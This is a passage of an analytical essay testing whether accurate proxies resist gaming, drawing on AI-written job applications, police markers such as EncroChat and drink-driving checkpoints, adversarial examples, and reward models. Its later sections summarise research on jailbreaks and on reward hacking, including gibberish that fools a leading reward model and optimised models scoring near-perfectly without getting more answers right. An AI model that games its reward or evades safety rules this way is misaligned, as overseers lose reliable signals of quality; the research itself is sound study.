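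Finally, a simulation can hold everything else constant, unlike a real market. Language models may have made freelancers better at the work as well as at applying for it, which could hide the effect of choosing less able people. A few months may also be too short for more able freelancers to lower their prices or leave the site. The rollout is better evidence of how employers reacted at first. The simulation is the only evidence here about the ability of the people they hired, but its reliability depends on its model.

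### When AI helps experts more

Making applications easier to write doesn't always make them less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models an application as the sum of the applicant's effort, their expertise, the boost they get from AI, and noise. In this model, AI's effect on how informative applications are depends mainly on whether experts or non-experts get the bigger boost.

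Suppose, for example, that expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, and the boost has a variance of 0.5. Everyone makes the same effort in the model, so effort doesn't affect the comparison.

| Situation | Variance in expertise that the application explains |
|---|---|
| **No AI** | 50% |
| **AI helps non-experts more** (correlation −0.5) | 23% |
| **AI's help has nothing to do with expertise** | 40% |
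| **AI helps experts more** (correlation 0.5) | 57% |

The third row shows that AI can do harm even if it doesn't favour non-experts, because the boost it gives then works like gaming ability in Frankel and Kartik's model. In the last row, AI increases the advantage experts already had, and applications become more informative.

Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or business pitches. Each wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged how likely each writer was to be an expert. ChatGPT increased their errors by 4 to 9%. The evaluators knew which texts were written with ChatGPT, so the additional errors came from the loss of information, not from deception about who had used AI.

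Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, however, ChatGPT made the judgments more accurate. It helped experts in this group much more than non-experts, perhaps because the experts knew enough of the field's vocabulary to direct it and notice its mistakes. So the same tool can widen the difference in effort between experts and non-experts in one group of applicants and shrink it in another.

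### The parts of a letter that ChatGPT couldn't improve

A field experiment in the Netherlands suggests that the effect also varies within a single document. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students write cover letters in the spring of 2024 for entry-level jobs at four large companies. Only some of the students could use ChatGPT, and recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing this.

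Letters written with ChatGPT were about 0.22 standard deviations better, and the weakest letters improved the most. But the students who used it were no more likely to get an interview. ChatGPT improved the introductions and closings, while recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter, neither of which improved significantly. The students had asked for help with the motivation section as often as with any other. ChatGPT removed more than a third of the language errors but used longer words, and these two effects on clarity may have cancelled out.

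This fits Cofone and Strandburg's thesis on a small scale, because the recruiters gave most weight to the parts that were hardest to fake. But the sample was small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect on interviews, and the students used GPT-3.5, an early model. Zaccaria, one of the researchers, calls the results a conservative estimate in *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* and expects more powerful tools to have more influence. A better model that interviews an applicant about her reasons might write a convincing motivation section too.

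In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at identifying the ones written with ChatGPT's help. When the researchers told them which ones these were, they gave higher marks to strong letters that students had written alone, but didn't mark the weaker ones differently. Disclosure therefore restored some of the value of writing a good letter unaided.

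### What employers can use instead

When applications become easy to fake, employers look for evidence that is harder to fake. On Freelancer.com, they turned to reputation. In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators' demand for more expensive evidence, such as a background check, rose by 6 to 9% when writers could use ChatGPT.

Reputation is harder to fake than a proposal because it takes many completed jobs to build, but capable newcomers don't have one yet. More than 70% of the freelancers in Galdin and Silbert's data had never won a job on the site, even before ChatGPT. A tailored proposal was one of the few ways they could show they were worth hiring. If employers ignore proposals and rely on past reviews, they hire fewer people who write well but work badly, but they also overlook more good people with no record.

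In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* (Tuck School of Business), Galdin suggests live conversations and perhaps live tests for more valuable jobs, or a short contract for the first 10% of the work before the employer commits to the rest. These are versions of the structured interview and the work sample, which predict performance fairly well.

But the validity figures for those methods come from studies that predate ChatGPT, when a candidate who wanted help had to find a person to give it. An employer who sends out a programming task today can't assume that the result still depends on the candidate's skill. The same is true of a video interview if the candidate can read suggested answers from a screen. Unskilled candidates still find it harder than skilled ones to do well on a supervised test at the employer's premises, but that may not be true if they take the same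 test unsupervised.

Whether AI help on such a test counts as gaming depends on the job. If the candidate will have the same tools at work and the employer cares only about the finished product, a test taken with AI may predict performance better than one taken without it. If the job requires her to check the tool's output or explain a decision to a client in person, she could pass the test with AI's help and still be unable to do the work.

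## What has policing shown?

Cofone and Strandburg's own example of an accurate proxy that is easy to game is a hideout that only gang members use. Suppose the police plan to raid it and arrest everyone inside. If the gang learns of the plan, it can move, or invite outsiders to parties there so that the police can't tell who belongs.

The link between hideout and membership is nearly perfect but incidental. If the gang needed that particular building, perhaps because it stood next to a private dock, moving would disrupt its business and the proxy would be harder to game.

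Cofone and Strandburg add two qualifications. First, breaking the link may take collective action, since one member who stays away protects only himself, and moving the whole gang takes planning. Second, a meeting place is seldom the basis for a final decision. Police may use it to decide whom to investigate, but prosecutors are unlikely to rest a case on where someone drinks. This second point offers limited reassurance, because a gang member whom police never investigate won't reach court.

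If buying last-minute air tickets with cash helps a drug courier's business, he has more to lose by changing the habit. Whether he changes it anyway depends on how often the police act on the proxy. Suppose that a search costs him $50,000 on average, and that police search 10% of the passengers who fit the profile and nobody else. Fitting the profile then costs him an average of $5,000 a trip, and he will change his habits if doing so costs less than that. If the police find that the profile works well and start to search half of those who fit it, he will pay up to $25,000 a trip to avoid fitting it. An accurate proxy can therefore increase the reward for evading it, because police have good reason to act on it more often.

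### Encrypted phones

A real counterpart to the hideout is EncroChat, a company whose phones sent encrypted messages only to one another. According to Germany's highest criminal court, the phones couldn't open websites, and customers bought them through anonymous channels for about €1,600 per six months (*EncroChat-Data may be used for the Investigation of serious criminal Offences*, Federal Court of Justice, 2022).

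French police began investigating EncroChat phones in 2017 because they kept finding them in operations against organised crime, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023). That alone didn't show that most users were criminals, since police who search suspected criminals will mainly find suspected criminals' phones. Better evidence came after investigators started reading the messages in April 2020 and soon established that at least 63.7% of the phones active in France were used for crime. The other 36.3% were inactive or awaiting analysis, so the true share could have been much higher. The sample was small, however. Computer Weekly reports 380 affected users in France, which would mean about 240 phones with proven criminal use.

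French prosecutors concluded that nearly all the customers were criminals, and Britain's National Crime Agency said that only criminals used the service. If so, treating everyone who owned one of these phones as a criminal would have flagged very few innocent people. Not owning one was much weaker evidence of innocence, because offenders who communicated in other ways didn't own one either.

On 13 June 2020 EncroChat discovered that police had broken into its system, and it told its users to throw away their handsets. It would have been hard for a single user to leave earlier, because EncroChat phones could reach only each other and all of his contacts would have had to leave with him. Because the company warned everyone at once, they could all leave together.

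Many users then moved to a similar service, Sky ECC. Eurojust (2021) reported that by February 2021 the authorities were monitoring about 70,000 of its users. Offenders could switch suppliers, but they still needed to communicate in secret, and for a time that need led them from one telltale network to another.

That changed as police took down more networks. Eurojust's *International operation takes down another encrypted messaging service used by criminals* describes a shift to smaller and custom-built tools. Criminals also turned to popular messaging apps, according to a statement from Europol, the EU's police agency, in Security Boulevard's *International Raids Shut Down Ghost Encrypted Messaging App* (2024). Europol explains that using several services keeps a whole criminal network from being exposed on one platform. Police can't treat having a popular app as a sign of crime, because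 millions of law-abiding people have it too.

EncroChat resembles the hideout, but it is a weak test of what happens when police disclose a proxy. Its users left because police could read their messages, and they would have left even if owning the phone had never aroused suspicion. The case does show that offenders can abandon an accurate marker within weeks if they have a strong enough reason and somebody coordinates the move.

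### When the marker decides the case

The German court's decision fits Cofone and Strandburg's second qualification. The court accepted that using an EncroChat phone was enough to make someone a suspect, given the phone's price and how people obtained it. But the lower court had relied on the defendant's messages about drug deals to convict him.

Turkish courts went further with ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The government blamed the failed coup of 2016 on the cleric Fethullah Gülen and alleged that only his followers used the app. JURIST's *ECHR rules Turkey breached rights convention in ByLock messaging app case* (2023) reports that anyone found to have downloaded it faced terrorism charges, whatever their messages contained.

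One of those convicted, a former teacher named Yüksel Yalçınkaya, took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled by 16 votes to 1 that Türkiye had violated his right to a fair trial, and by 11 votes to 6 that it had violated the rule against punishment without law (European Court of Human Rights, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences*, 2023). It later reached the same conclusions on 239 similar applications and again criticised the Turkish courts' "categorical approach" to use of the app (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Türkiye*). The Turkish government rejects the court's reasoning. *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling*, published by the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, argues that the first judgment disregarded evidence linking the app to Gülen's movement. It also quotes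 the court's figure of about 100,000 identified users.

A marker of this kind can therefore become the final basis for decisions on a large scale. Nobody could undo a download that the authorities had already traced, so the record had become an index, in Spence's sense, and gaming was no longer the main danger. This kept members of the movement from escaping the charge, but it also left a person who had downloaded the app for innocent reasons unable to correct the mistake.

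### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

The evidence from phones and apps comes from single cases without a comparison group. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, which has one, in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Drunk-driving checks had been extremely rare there until police ran a crackdown for the study in 2010 and a larger one in 2011, which covered 183 police stations and about 30 million people.

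Before the trial, each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned stations to three groups. Stations in the first group always held their checkpoints at the top-ranked place, on the best day of the week when possible. Stations in the second rotated their checkpoints among the three places on random days, and those in the control group held none. The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 in the evening, one to three times a week, for one to three months.

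If drivers never reacted, the fixed checkpoint should have worked better, because it was always at the most productive spot. The table compares each policy with the control group. The accident figures cover each station's whole area, during the crackdown and for 90 days afterwards.

| | Rotating checkpoints | Fixed checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| **Night-time accidents** | 35% fewer | No significant change |
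| **Night-time deaths** | 36% fewer | No significant change |
| **Drunk drivers caught at the second-best place after the crackdown** | 63% fewer | 32% fewer |

The difference between the two policies is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths, which were rarer.

The number of drunk drivers caught also suggests that drivers learned about the checkpoints. Police caught fewer per night at fixed checkpoints when they checked more often, but this did not happen at rotating checkpoints. Police also caught about as many per night at rotating checkpoints as at fixed ones, even though they spent much of their time at worse locations.

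Police may catch fewer drunk drivers because the checkpoints lead people to stay sober or stay at home, or because drunk drivers game the checkpoints by taking another road. Accident figures help to distinguish the two. Accidents fell where the checkpoints rotated, so some people there must have stopped driving drunk. Where the checkpoint stayed in one place, police caught fewer drunk drivers but accidents didn't fall significantly, which suggests that many had changed their route.

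The last row of the table shows that police found 32% fewer drivers on the second-best road than in the control group. This complicates the account above, because police should have found more drivers there if they had simply moved from the best road. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met police on one main road expected to meet them on the next one too. The effect wore off after about 39 days, and drivers could also have used smaller roads that police never checked.

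A breath test is very accurate, and a drunk driver can do little to pass it. But the police can test only the drivers who reach the checkpoint, and they stopped just 13% of those. Cofone and Strandburg treat patchy enforcement like this as a loose proxy, because the places where police look are an incomplete guide to where people break the law. On that view, the result supports the thesis that accurate proxies are hard to game, since drivers gamed the patchy enforcement and not the breath test. A test's error rate among the people who take it therefore can't show whether the whole system resists gaming. To judge that, police would also have to count the offenders who never took the test.

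Secrecy offered little protection either. The researchers considered announcing the crackdown in some areas but didn't, because they couldn't be sure all drivers would hear about it. Drivers in the fixed areas learned where the checkpoint was by driving past it. Their estimated initial beliefs were so vague that a few encounters were enough to change them.

Drivers' knowledge might even have helped the police. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of drivers' learning to the data and used it to simulate other policies. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best crackdown lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that police were checking every road. If drivers had correctly understood the crackdown's intensity and length, the best one would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road. These results come from a model, but they show that police who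 want to deter people may benefit when the public knows part of their strategy.

### How far crime is tied to place

Drunk drivers can often take another road home, but other offences depend more on where they happen. In hot-spot policing, police concentrate patrols on the few blocks with the most crime, using past crime on a block as a proxy for future crime there. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a study of Seattle in which 4.5% of blocks accounted for half of all reported incidents over 14 years.

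If the choice of block were as incidental as the gang's choice of hideout, offenders would move when patrols arrived. Criminologists call this displacement, and Banerjee and colleagues summarise the mixed results of experiments that looked for it:

- In Jersey City, Weisburd and Green (1995) found that crime in areas near the patrolled hot spots fell relative to areas further away. Displacement to neighbouring blocks would have raised it.
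- Ratcliffe and colleagues (2011) found only limited displacement.
- In Bogotá, Blattman and colleagues (2017) found suggestive evidence that extra patrols pushed property crime onto other streets, but little sign that they displaced violent crime.

The Bogotá result is what we would expect if some offences depend on place more than others. A thief may find an equally good target on the next street, but many assaults grow out of a quarrel in a particular bar or between people who live on the same block. The block would then be a proxy for violence that offenders can't easily evade. However, the studies measured where crime went and didn't examine why it stayed.

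Displacement may also be low because offenders haven't yet noticed that anything has changed, rather than because moving is hard, a possibility that also applied to the charity newsletter. Banerjee and colleagues point out that people have to know a police strategy before they can get around it. If offenders learn slowly, police do best to concentrate on the worst places. If offenders learn quickly and have good alternatives, police do better to spread out unpredictably. There is little evidence on how quickly offenders learn. Some crackdowns reduced crime long after they ended, while the effects of others disappeared quickly.

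Offenders who can't move may find other ways to adapt. Banerjee and colleagues also mention a study of Chilean fish vendors, who learned to disguise illegal sales from inspectors, particularly where enforcement was intense. A researcher who checked only whether vendors had moved would have missed this.

### People who want to avoid notice

People apply for jobs and loans, and a job applicant must show the employer something that an unqualified person may find hard to acquire. An offender, by contrast, wants to avoid any decision by the police. He usually doesn't need to acquire anything, and only has to stop showing whatever gives him away or stay out of the places where police look for it. He can easily take a different road if his route gives him away, but a feature that is part of how the crime works is hard to drop.

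Cofone and Strandburg note that people can't easily avoid an algorithm that uses data they can't help generating in daily life. A person can choose a road without a checkpoint but may be unable to travel without leaving a trace in payment or phone records.

Gaming is also harder to measure in policing because offenders want to avoid notice. A lender who approves an applicant by mistake finds out when the loan goes unpaid, but police who miss a drunk driver learn nothing if he gets home safely. A proxy may therefore look accurate in police records only because the offenders who evade it don't appear in them.

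### Why a few determined offenders can matter most

Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide when offenders are rare. Drunk driving is fairly common, and 2.26% of drivers were drunk in the final round of checks in the Rajasthan trial, where police stopped vehicles at random or at fixed intervals. For a far rarer and more serious offence, such as planning a terrorist attack, a hypothetical rate would be ten people in a million.

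Now suppose that police have an excellent screen for each offence. It flags 99% of offenders and only 1% of innocent people. For a million people, the results would be:

| | Drunk driving | Planning an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Offenders** | 22,600 | 10 |
| **Offenders flagged** | 22,374 | About 10 |
| **Innocent people flagged** | 9,774 | About 10,000 |
| **Share of flagged people who are offenders** | 70% | 0.1% |
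| **Overall error rate** | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| **Overall error rate if every offender evades the screen** | 3.2% | 1.0% |

Both screens have the same error rates, but a person flagged for drunk driving is probably guilty, while only one in a thousand people flagged for planning an attack is. The results differ because of the base rate, which is the share of people screened who are offenders.

The last row matters most for gaming. If every drunk driver learned to evade the first screen, its overall error rate would triple and somebody would notice. If all ten attackers evaded the second, it would catch no attackers, but its error rate would still round to 1.0% because almost all of its errors involve innocent people.

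The second screen at first misses an average of 0.1 offenders (1% of ten). If just one of the ten finds a reliable way round it, the average rises to 1.09, about eleven times as many. The police might reasonably worry about that person even if the other nine would find evasion too difficult. A determined attacker may also accept difficulties that would deter an ordinary offender, so the extra difficulty of gaming a proxy may protect it against most people but not against him.

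Because attackers are rare, it is also hard to establish how accurate such a screen is. Suppose that police test it on the ten attackers they know of, and it flags all ten. A screen that catches only 74% of attackers would pass this test about one time in 20, so the result is weak evidence that the screen catches 99%. The test also covers only attackers whom police identified, and the most careful may not be among them.

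Cofone and Strandburg infer that a proxy with a low error rate is hard to game. This inference is weakest for rare and very harmful offences. To rely on it there, police would need to know how often a screen misses offenders in particular, and how hard it would be for the most determined offenders to evade. Average error rates are more informative for common offences with modest penalties.

### Predictions too poor to game

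At the other extreme, some proxies are so inaccurate that evasion hardly matters. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, sold US police forces software that used past crime reports to predict where and when crimes would happen. The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, received 80 predictions a day in 2018. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a police shift of just over 11 hours and a box about 500 feet across.

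The Markup, a news organisation, compared these predictions with reported crimes over ten months. It left out the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the box, since a patrol might have deterred the crime. It counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the box during the shift, and enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to make a match more likely.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
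|---|---|---|
| **Predictions** | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| **Share of predictions that were correct** | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| **Reported crimes** | 139 | 116 |
| **Reported crimes that the software predicted** | 20 | 8 |

The software predicted 34 of 336 reported crimes across all the types it covered. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of its 23,631 predictions came true. Both counts omit unreported crimes.

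The success rate was low partly because the crimes were rare. Plainfield had 139 robberies and assaults in ten months, so even a good forecaster would usually be wrong about a single block on a single shift. The Markup's judgment that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map seems too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so those predictions covered roughly 2% of the city's area and hours, yet they included 14% of the crimes. For burglary the figures are about 3% and 7%. The software did better than chance, but perhaps no better than an officer who knew the area. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also used it, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

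Cofone and Strandburg cite these results as an example of lopsided errors. They say police forces complain when software misses a crime but not when it raises a false alarm, so the designer allows many false alarms. The Plainfield figures only partly fit this explanation, because the software raised thousands of false alarms and still missed 302 of the 336 crimes.

Gaming could hardly have made this proxy worse. If burglars had obtained the predictions and avoided every box, the police would have lost the chance to anticipate eight of 116 burglaries. Burglars could gain more from knowing where officers will patrol, even if the predictions behind the patrols were bad. That wasn't a risk in Plainfield, where the police say they never used the software to direct patrols.

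## Can a highly accurate machine-learning model be easy to fool?

Machine-learning models often combine hundreds or thousands of features, many of which look easy to change. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that this could encourage gaming. They add that one algorithm may replace many human decision-makers, so a trick that works on it works wherever it is used. An algorithm also can't use judgment. An interviewer may notice that every candidate has started wearing a suit and stop giving credit for it, but an unmodified model returns the same result whenever it receives the same data.

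In their 2019 article, they nevertheless argue that models with many features are hard to game. People struggle to understand a complicated formula, and anyone who did understand it would probably have to change many features together. The difficulty of gaming the model depends on how hard it is to make all those changes together, not on how hard it is to change the easiest feature.

That explanation works reasonably well for a person who would have to change many habits at once, but poorly for a digital file, because a computer can calculate thousands of coordinated changes and make them all in a moment.

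### Ten thousand small changes

The simplest model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone raises every feature that has a positive weight by a small amount ε (epsilon) and lowers every feature that has a negative weight by the same amount. With n features, the score rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If a model has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, and each feature changes by ε = 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the features are pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1, nobody would see a change of 0.01. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01, so ordinary noise wouldn't reveal the weakness.

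Such a model can be very accurate. In a hypothetical example, a model uses 10,000 features. Each averages 0.01 higher among qualified people than among unqualified ones, and varies independently within each group with a standard deviation of 0.25. A single feature barely distinguishes the groups, but the sum of all of them separates the groups well. The table compares this model with an equally accurate one that relies on a single strong feature.

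| | One strong feature | 10,000 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct decisions before anyone responds** | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| **Average gap between the groups in each feature** | 1 | 0.01 |
| **Unqualified people who pass after closing that gap** | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| **Total change needed, added over all features** | 1 | 100 |

The model with many features is 100 times harder to game if the effort of gaming grows with the total change, but 100 times easier if the only limit is how much any one feature can change before somebody notices. Cofone and Strandburg's argument about complexity assumes that effort grows with the total change.

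### Images that fool a classifier

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small to see could make a neural network misclassify images it had classified correctly. Some of the altered images also fooled a second network that had learned from different data. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used the arithmetic above to explain this weakness. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way.

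In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether something other than flukes in the training data made the networks easy to fool. They altered each training image slightly until a network put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images, which all looked mislabelled to a person, and tested it on ordinary ones. On a standard set of small photographs with ten categories, it was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

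The new network could only have learned this from the faint patterns that the alterations added. Those patterns therefore occur in real photographs and help predict what the photographs show. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features. They predict well on new data, but anyone with the right software can change them without changing the object in the picture.

Cofone and Strandburg would call these incidental links, which they treat as rare exceptions. Such links seem to be normal in image recognition, because a network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, even one that is easy to alter.

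Researchers measure the problem by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each one within a small limit. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best ordinary accuracy on one set of photographs was close to 100%, while their own best model had a robust accuracy of 74% on the same set. They projected that larger models and more data would raise robust accuracy only to about 90%. They estimated that people would do no better, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object.

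Language models have a similar weakness. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Larger models learn more efficiently from training on attacks, but extra computing power helps attacks more than it helps this training. One study the paper covers found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within families of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

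### Reward models

Adversarial examples usually come from researchers trying to break a classifier, but a learned score can also become a target in ordinary use, as happens with reward models. A developer who wants a language model to give good answers can't pay people to grade millions of them. Instead, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

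The score is a proxy for the quality of the answer, and the language model is the decision subject. Gaming can happen without anyone intending it, because training makes every kind of high-scoring answer more common, whether or not the answer is good. Volunteering for five years is harder for uncommitted people than for committed ones, which keeps the uncommitted from doing it, but a bad answer that scores well may be no harder to produce than a good one.

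In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, because human judgments are expensive, and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the same answers with the large one. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score, which represented true quality, rose at first, peaked and then fell. This effect is known as over-optimisation.

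One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. True quality followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in true quality and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The square of d is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. Quality peaks when d reaches α/2β and is back where it started at α/β. Halving β therefore makes the peak twice as high and puts it twice as far away. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

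Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus independent noise that is normally distributed or stays within narrow limits, choosing answers with higher scores would improve quality less than the scores suggest, but it would never lower quality on average. So some answers must have had scores that were wrong in a way that made stronger optimisation more likely to select them.

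Reward models gave better results when they were larger or had more training data. Gao and colleagues had expected two reward models with the same test error to resist optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this. Cofone and Strandburg would predict something similar. But *Reward Under Attack* (2026) summarises the findings on size as showing that larger reward models delay the decline without preventing it.

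Adding more data improves true quality only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model, that the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments well, although a plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fitted almost as well.

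### Does test accuracy predict resistance?

A reward model's accuracy is how often it scores the better answer higher in a fixed set of test answers. Several groups have checked whether this accuracy predicts what happens once a developer optimises against the score.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of wrong labels. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies, and measured how much of the possible improvement each proxy delivered. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a widely used accuracy test and compared 113 reward models' scores on it with the quality of the answers those models selected. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained each of four language models against 13 reward models.

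These three studies measured how good the final answers were. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, came closer to measuring gaming. For 14 reward models that grade mathematics, they calculated how far the measured score diverged from the true result as they selected the best of up to 1,024 answers. They then tried 16 ways of testing accuracy to see which best predicted this divergence.

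| Study | How the researchers optimised | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Malik and colleagues** | Best of 16 answers | 0.87 |
| **Wen and colleagues** | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| **Wen and colleagues** | Reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| **Shang and colleagues** | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| **Kim and colleagues**, one human solution against one machine-written error | Best-of-n | 0.10 to 0.18 |
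| **Kim and colleagues**, three correct and three wrong answers from varied models | Best-of-n | 0.92 to 0.97 |

(The last two rows give only the strength of the relationship, calculated from the published r² values.)

The correlations tend to be lower for reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Picking the best of 16 answers only selects from what the language model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can lead it to write answers unlike any in the test. When Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, low accuracy went with poor results, but reward models with accuracies from about 50% to 69% did about equally well. Some highly accurate ones did badly because their developers had built them from a different base model than the language model in training. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is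 necessary for good results but does not guarantee them.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, and Shang and colleagues show mathematically why this can mislead. A wrong score does little harm if the language model almost never writes that answer, or if the score is too low to make the answer more common. Some mistakes even help, because training can get stuck on mediocre answers that a language model often writes, and a reward model that scores them too low pushes training towards better ones. Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore some of the harmless mistakes, which usually improved its predictions, but the correlations stayed below 0.4.

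Kim and colleagues' two results show that how well a reward model's accuracy predicts over-optimisation depends on the test. In the first design, people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The human solutions were much shorter than machine-written ones usually are, so a reward model could score well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. In the second design, correct and wrong answers came from a range of language models, style was a much poorer clue to which were correct, and accuracy predicted over-optimisation very well.

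This supports a narrower version of Cofone and Strandburg's thesis, namely that a proxy that can tell qualified from unqualified cases even when they look alike is harder to game than one that has been tried only on easy cases. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports a related finding that pessimistic evaluations predict later performance better than averages do.

But even the better test used answers that language models wrote in the normal way, and high accuracy on such answers offers little protection against a deliberate search for weaknesses. The reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 picked the best of four answers about 84% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Yet in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) produced meaningless text that this model scored above GPT-5's answers in 97.6% to 100% of cases. Random strings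 never outscored GPT-5's answers, so adding them to the test would not have revealed the problem.

*reWordBench* (2025) reports that more ordinary changes to the test material, such as paraphrasing, also substantially reduced the accuracy of both small and large reward models, in many cases to below chance. In *Reward Under Attack*, language models trained on scores for each step of their reasoning earned nearly perfect scores, while the share of their answers that were correct stagnated.

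A reward model's low error rate can mislead for the same reason as with the charity newsletter. Few bad answers in an ordinary test fool a good reward model, but only because nobody has searched for the ones that do.

### Why a loan applicant has less freedom

Most people who face a decision about a loan or a job can't change a model's inputs as freely as someone editing an image file can. A lender's model may use income, debts, past payments and years in the same job, and an applicant can't improve all of these slightly overnight. To raise her income she has to find better-paid work or longer hours, and her past payments are already on record. The features also constrain one another, since a higher salary should show up in her tax records and her bank balance.

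For such data, the effort does add up across features, as Cofone and Strandburg assume. In the hypothetical comparison above, this made the model with many features 100 times harder to game. Complexity gives less protection against people just below the cutoff, who may need to change only one or two features. It also gives less protection if a few features largely determine the model's output.

Searching for a model's weaknesses also requires some access to it. An applicant who has the formula can calculate the best changes directly. Without it, she needs a way to test many versions of her application and see how the score changes. Zhang and colleagues needed only the scores that the reward model returned, but a lender normally gives an applicant one decision, often a plain yes or no, so she learns very little from each attempt. She may also have to wait before she applies again. Knowing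 that income and past payments count is not enough to carry out this kind of search.

This second protection is weaker than the first. Szegedy found that the same altered image can fool two different networks, which suggests that people could practise on a similar model of their own. If many employers buy the same screening software, someone with access to one copy could find changes that work on every copy.

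### Decisions based on uploaded files

The protection against gaming largely disappears when a model judges a file that the subject supplies. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, and the person who uploads it can change any of them. The table compares how freely subjects can alter different kinds of data, based on who records the data rather than on a count of known frauds.

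| Data | Who records it | What the subject can change |
|---|---|---|
| **Income or employment in an official database** | Employer or agency | Little, except by changing jobs or hours |
| **Photograph taken at a counter** | Official | Face, expression and clothing |
| **Uploaded photograph** | Subject | Every pixel, perhaps invisibly |
| **Scanned payslip or certificate** | Subject | Every pixel, as well as the stated facts |
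| **Essay or cover letter** | Subject | Every word, though a reader can see the result |

Suppose an insurer uses a model to estimate repair costs from photographs that customers send in. Damage is closely linked to repair cost because it causes the cost, but a customer could raise the estimate by altering the pixels, without damaging the car. Bambauer and Zarsky call this altered input, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that it can work even when the real feature is fixed, hard to change or closely tied to the criterion. Their usual reply is that subjects rarely record the data, which doesn't apply here because the customer supplies the photographs.

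Changes to text are harder to hide, because a reader can see every word. A recruiter would reject an application full of gibberish. But if software ranks 5,000 applications and a recruiter reads only the top 50, an applicant could look for wording that reads naturally and happens to score well. AI had already made written applications less informative by making them easy to tailor, without applicants having to search for a scoring model's weaknesses.

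Scanned documents are an intermediate case, because how easily a forger can fool the software depends on what it checks. If a lender's software only reads the salary from a payslip and compares it with tax records, changing the pixels doesn't help. If a model instead judges from the image whether the payslip is genuine, a forger can combine a false salary with changes that make the forgery look authentic to the model. The model may have caught nearly every forgery in its test set, but the people who made those forgeries weren't trying to fool it.

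## How can a proxy be made harder to game without losing accuracy?

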